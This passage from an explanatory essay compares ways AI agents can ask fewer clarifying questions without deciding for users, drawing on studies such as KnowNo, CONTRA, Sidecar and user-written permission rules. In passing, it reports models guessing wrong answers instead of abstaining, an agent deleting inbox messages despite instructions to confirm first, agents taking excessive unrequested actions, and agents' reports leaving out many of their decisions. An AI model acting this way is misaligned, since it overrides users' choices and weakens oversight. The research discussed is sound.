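If competition pushed every company strongly in the same direction, their models would probably behave alike by now. On one related measure they don't. In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported how often leading models guessed when they didn't know a fact. It took the questions that each model failed to answer correctly and calculated the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

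| Model | Guessed instead of abstaining |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The firm ran some of these models at different effort settings, which might explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Gemini 4 Carbon also reached first place in the firm's overall ranking in October. A model can evidently rank at the top while usually admitting when it doesn't know something, though a ranking of capabilities doesn't measure sales.

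OpenAI has reported a much lower hallucination rate than 59%, though for an earlier version of GPT-6 Astra than the one in the table. According to InfoQ (2026), the company measured a rate of 4.2% for that version in an internal evaluation, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests probably also count different things. Suppose a model answers 930 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 42 wrong and abstains on 28. Its wrong answers are 4.2% of all the questions, but 60% of the 70 it didn't answer correctly. Both figures would be accurate, so a company could advertise whichever looked better.

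These tests measure abstention rather than clarifying questions, and an assistant that checks what its user means can still make up an answer once it understands the question. In the office tasks described earlier, which used models from 2025, OpenAI's model asked most often and Google's never asked. Google's newer models are now the least likely to guess at facts, so the guessing rates might suggest the opposite result. The models belong to different generations, so this mismatch may mean little. But OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as readier to ask than its predecessors, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate of the four.

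## Ways to ask less without deciding for the user

An assistant can ask fewer questions by guessing more, but then it makes choices that belonged to the user. Researchers have tried four ways of reducing interruptions without just guessing: asking only when the answer matters, training models to ask easier questions, going ahead while showing the assumptions, and letting users set rules in advance. Each defers to the user somewhat less than asking every time would, and how much less depends on who makes a choice and whether they make it before or after it takes effect.

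### Asking only when the answer changes the result

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan their steps. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which one to use. The model writes several possible next actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the software discards those below a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, but if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

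Language models' probabilities are often unreliable, so KnowNo sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers. For the folder clean-up, a developer might collect 99 earlier requests, find out what each user meant, and list the probabilities the model gave to those correct meanings, from highest to lowest. The developer then uses the 85th probability as the threshold, to keep the correct meaning among the options in at least 85% of future cases.

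Suppose that number is 0.20. The model now gives a probability of 0.65 to deleting only the logs, 0.25 to deleting the logs and "old_results", and 0.10 to deleting everything untouched for two years. Two options are above 0.20, so the agent asks about "old_results".

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a worse model leaves more options above the threshold and so asks more often. In a kitchen test, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that used the same probabilities without this calibration:

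| | Asked for help | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 51% |
| Simpler method | 81% | 75% |
| KnowNo | 67% | 76% |

KnowNo asked less than the simpler method, but it still asked in two-thirds of the tasks. When the robot sorted toy food over several steps, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues assumed that people would answer correctly, and did not measure whether people would find so many questions annoying.

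An 85% success rate also doesn't specify which 15% of tasks fail. Like any fixed confidence threshold, KnowNo's is the same whatever the stakes. KnowNo can also ask when the answer doesn't matter, for example when two drinks pass the threshold and the person would be happy with either.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, test whether an answer would matter before their coding agent asks for it. The method has five steps:

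1. A language model writes many candidate questions about a programming request, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that have nothing to do with how the program should behave, and those that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on the same inputs.
4. It keeps the question only if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in each group must agree, so that a single bug doesn't count as a difference.
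5. It asks up to five of these questions, one at a time, and skips any that earlier replies have settled.

Fang and colleagues tried this on 419 incomplete requests, each with a list of questions worth asking, and 80 complete ones. These are averages across four models:

| Method | Share of its questions that were on the list | Share of the listed questions that it asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides when to ask | 42% | 19% |
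| ClarifyGPT, an earlier method | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

CONTRA asked twice as many of the listed questions as a model that decided for itself when to ask, and no larger share of its questions were unnecessary. But more than half of its questions were still not on the list, and the answers barely improved the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of programs passed their tests, compared with 62.5% when the model decided when to ask. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3% and 56.1%. Fang and colleagues point out that the model also has to implement the answer correctly. A developer who answered several questions for a gain of one or two percentage points might reasonably feel they had wasted their time.

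The agent in the folder could run a similar check by listing the files it would remove under each answer. If "untouched for a year" and "untouched for 18 months" produce the same list, it doesn't need to ask which the programmer meant, but if only one list includes "old_results", it should ask.

This design leaves the user every choice that the test identifies as important, but the test misses some. When Fang and colleagues removed the step that runs the programs, GPT-5-mini asked 38.9% of the listed questions instead of 34.6%, but it also asked many more unnecessary ones. So the step had been discarding some useful questions, and the agent answered those itself.

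The wording of the question matters too. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), which examines what stops an agent before an irreversible change, concludes that asking helps only when the answer shows which of the possible records the user means. "Shall I delete the old files?" doesn't help, because a programmer thinking only of the logs would say yes without revealing that they meant only the logs. The agent may also miss the ambiguity if its search tool returns only one of the matching folders.

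### Training for fewer and easier questions

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained the model itself instead of adding a check around it. They shortened detailed software requests from an average of 194 words to 11. The agent worked from these vague versions and could question a simulated user who had the full text. Its reward was the usual task score plus scores for its questions and for following the user's preferences.

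The question score depended on how much work the answer took. The examples below apply it to the folder:

| Kind of question | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, because the user already has the answer | "Do you want to delete the logs or compress them?" | +0.05 in total if every question is easy |
| One the user thinks about but can't answer | "Why did the last programmer keep these?" | −0.1 each |
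| One that makes the user do extra work | "Do your backups include 'old_results'?" | −0.5 each |

The simulated users had 20 different preferences, such as one question at a time, multiple-choice questions only, or no questions at all. If the agent asked a question of a user who wanted none, it lost a full point, the same amount it could earn for a perfect result. This penalty is consistent with the user's stated wish, but it also trains the agent to guess no matter how unsure it is.

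In preliminary experiments without a bonus or penalties for questions, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions, and Sun and colleagues counted 51% of them as good. With both in place, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. The penalties removed most of the bad questions, but the number of good ones also fell, from 2.39 to 1.02. The agent may not have needed the good questions it stopped asking. In the main experiment, it was slightly better at finding the code to change when training included the question score (56.3 out of 100) than when it didn't (53.4).

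The fixed penalty is a problem when a question is hard but important. Suppose asking about the backups would raise the agent's chance of success from 80% to 95%. The agent would gain 0.15 points on average from the better result but lose 0.5 for the question, so it learns to guess. Every failure gets the same reward, so the agent would still guess even if a wrong guess destroyed two days of measurements.

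Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the trained model, the same model before training, and GPT-5, in 300 sessions altogether:

| | Before training | After training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed | 70% | 71% | 85% |
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |

Training with penalties produced a model that asked questions much more often than the original. It asked in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and people considered the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. They rated it almost as highly as GPT-5, although it fixed fewer problems.

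Some participants complained that the trained model asked too many questions, repeated them or made them too general. It sometimes went in circles when the person couldn't supply a detail. Participants also found that it asked more questions that took real effort to answer than the other models did, even though training heavily penalized them. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated users and real people. The participants could see the full description of the problem and the correct fix, so someone with a vague problem of their own would find the same questions harder.

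Fewer questions aren't always better if people can answer them together. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that asks yes-or-no questions before it writes a feature and keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit. Programmers can dismiss questions that don't interest them. In pilots, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, while too few left them waiting for more, so the final version showed five at a time. Fourteen programmers tried it, and they had a more accurate understanding of how the code worked than when they used an ordinary planning agent. The study was small, but it suggests that people can make many decisions without many separate interruptions.

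### Going ahead and showing the assumptions

An agent can also keep working and let the user object. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent. Sidecar is for "micro-waits", the short periods when an agent is working and its user has little to do. The agent never stops for an answer. While it works, another language model reads its reasoning and code and lists choices that the user's request left open. The user can click on a choice to open a card with the evidence, discuss it, and prepare a correction.

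Sixteen people at a technology company worked on a short web or video project with Sidecar and another without it. These are their median ratings out of 7:

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt their attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Found the work mentally demanding | 2.5 | 5.0 |

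Six people said Sidecar helped them notice an unwanted choice during the run. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and intervened. Typical waits were about as long with Sidecar as without it (72 and 76 seconds), and mental effort was higher, so a company that measured only waiting time or mental effort would have missed this benefit.

Participants in the study by Pu and colleagues opened 40% of the suggestions, some of which were ideas for new features. They could read a short version of each suggestion without opening it. Pu and colleagues did not count how many unwanted choices people missed. Some participants didn't want to make every choice. A designer without a coding background had deliberately left the choice of algorithm to the agent and would rather have heard about spacing and fonts. Another participant was overwhelmed when a new suggestion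 arrived while they were still following up the last one.

Sidecar helps only users who are watching. For people who come back later, Fang and colleagues also made an add-on for Claude Code that reports the agent's choices once it has finished. In 40 programming tasks, the add-on listed 262 decisions, of which 116 were missing from the agent's own account. With the add-on, 46% of the decisions in the agent's final reports came with an explanation of what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what else it could have done, up from 3%. But in one demonstration, the agent took 40 seconds to write the code and the add-on took another 90 to report on it.

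In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the alternatives changes what people conclude. In their example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and finds a price that matches the website but is wrong for this class. The teacher can check every step the agent took without learning that residency affects the price.

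In their experiment, 48 people gave an estimate for a data question, saw an AI's analysis and then gave another estimate. They saw either a single analysis with an extreme result, or several defensible analyses that made different choices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured overreliance by the weight people gave to the extreme result, which researchers usually calculate as

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

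If someone starts at 10, sees an analysis that gives 50 and moves to 40, they have moved 30 of the 40 points towards it, which is a weight of 0.75. People who saw several analyses gave extreme results less weight and finished closer to the middle of the possible answers. People who didn't see several rarely thought of a specific alternative to try. Reading several analyses took more mental effort, but showing nine instead of three added little, so a small sample may be enough.

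In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), showing people the agent's requirements and assumptions made them more confident but did not meaningfully improve their judgements. A list of assumptions may tell users what the agent did without helping them see what would have suited them better.

Showing assumptions afterwards also comes too late for some actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally and An, 2026), 20 students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom with advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm anything irreversible that other people would see. When the agent acted without showing them a preview, they regretted delegating the task, even if they rated the result a success. So a good guess wasn't enough, partly because they wanted to make the decision themselves.

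The agent could move the logs and "old_results" from the folder to a recoverable bin, then report that it took "old" to mean untouched for a year. The programmer can overrule the agent's choice, but if they don't read the report before the bin empties, the files are permanently deleted.

### Setting rules in advance

Users can also make some decisions before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, using the simulated day mentioned earlier and participants from outside the software industry. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the tasks called for. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a language model decided which actions needed approval. The third group wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"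 for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approves every action | AI selects what to ask about | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules cut the number of prompts by 39%, but blocked far fewer excessive actions. They also didn't reliably save time compared with approving everything, because people had to write them first. The time saved could grow over weeks of use, since users write the rules only once.

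People mostly chose to be asked. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When a prompt appeared for an excessive action, people who had written rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. The gap exists partly because the strictest people had chosen "never", so the action was blocked automatically and they saw no prompt. But even if those 31 blocks count as refusals, the approval rate is 58%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, much as answering questions led people to check less in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, though Yan did not test this.

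Approving an excessive action isn't always a mistake, since some participants may have been glad to have the insurance. Participants were also not assigned to groups entirely at random, because Yan recruited extra people directly into the group that wrote rules.

Rules seem more useful when they settle in advance what the agent must ask about. Ma and colleagues describe an OpenClaw user who kept one rule, "nothing sends without a human", and limited their involvement to that decision. Another user complained that the agent kept asking permission for steps they had already authorised. These users objected to having to answer the agent in the middle of a run, but not to supervising it before or after, or to watching it work.

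A rule also needs software that enforces it. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Yan's prototype used a language model to match an agent's tools to the rules. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

A rule against deleting anything would protect the programmer's measurements without the agent having to ask. But the rule doesn't define "old", so the agent might still move a source file that the program loads, and break the program.

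### One request, four designs

Suppose the clean-up takes the agent 10 minutes without interruption. The agent can't see the programmer's backups, and the programmer doesn't remember whether they include "old_results". Checking would take 8 minutes. The times below are invented, but the behaviour follows from how each design works:

| Design | What the agent does | Time to finish | Who decides about "old_results" |
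|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if the answer changes the result | Asks whether it can delete "old_results", and waits while the programmer checks | 18 minutes | The programmer, before anything happens |
| Trained to ask easy questions | Spends a minute asking whether to delete or compress the logs, then guesses about "old_results" | 11 minutes | The agent |
| Shows its assumptions | Moves everything to a bin that empties after 30 days, and reports what it assumed | 10 minutes | The agent, unless the programmer reads the report in time |
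| Follows a rule that allows deletion | Deletes both the logs and "old_results" | 10 minutes | The programmer, but without these measurements in mind |

Only the design that asks about "old_results" guarantees that the programmer decides while the measurements are still safe. It takes 80% longer than the fastest two, so a company that compared only these times would reject it. If the measurements took two working days (960 minutes) to collect, 8 minutes of checking is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of losing them by more than 8/960, or about 0.8 percentage points.

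Yan's results show the same conflict with real people. The group that approved every action was the slowest and saw the most prompts, but it also blocked excessive actions most often. A company judging by either speed or number of prompts would have chosen the AI that selected what to ask about.

The slow design needn't be as slow as the table suggests, because the agent can keep working while it waits. It could ask about "old_results" at the start, clean up the logs in the meantime, and leave the measurements alone until the programmer replies. If the reply comes within 10 minutes, the question causes no delay. If it never comes, the measurements are still there, though the folder is a little untidy. A standing rule against permanent deletion would protect the measurements if the agent misjudged what was safe to delete. For choices the programmer can easily reverse, such as which logs to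 compress, the agent could give a short list of its assumptions instead of asking.
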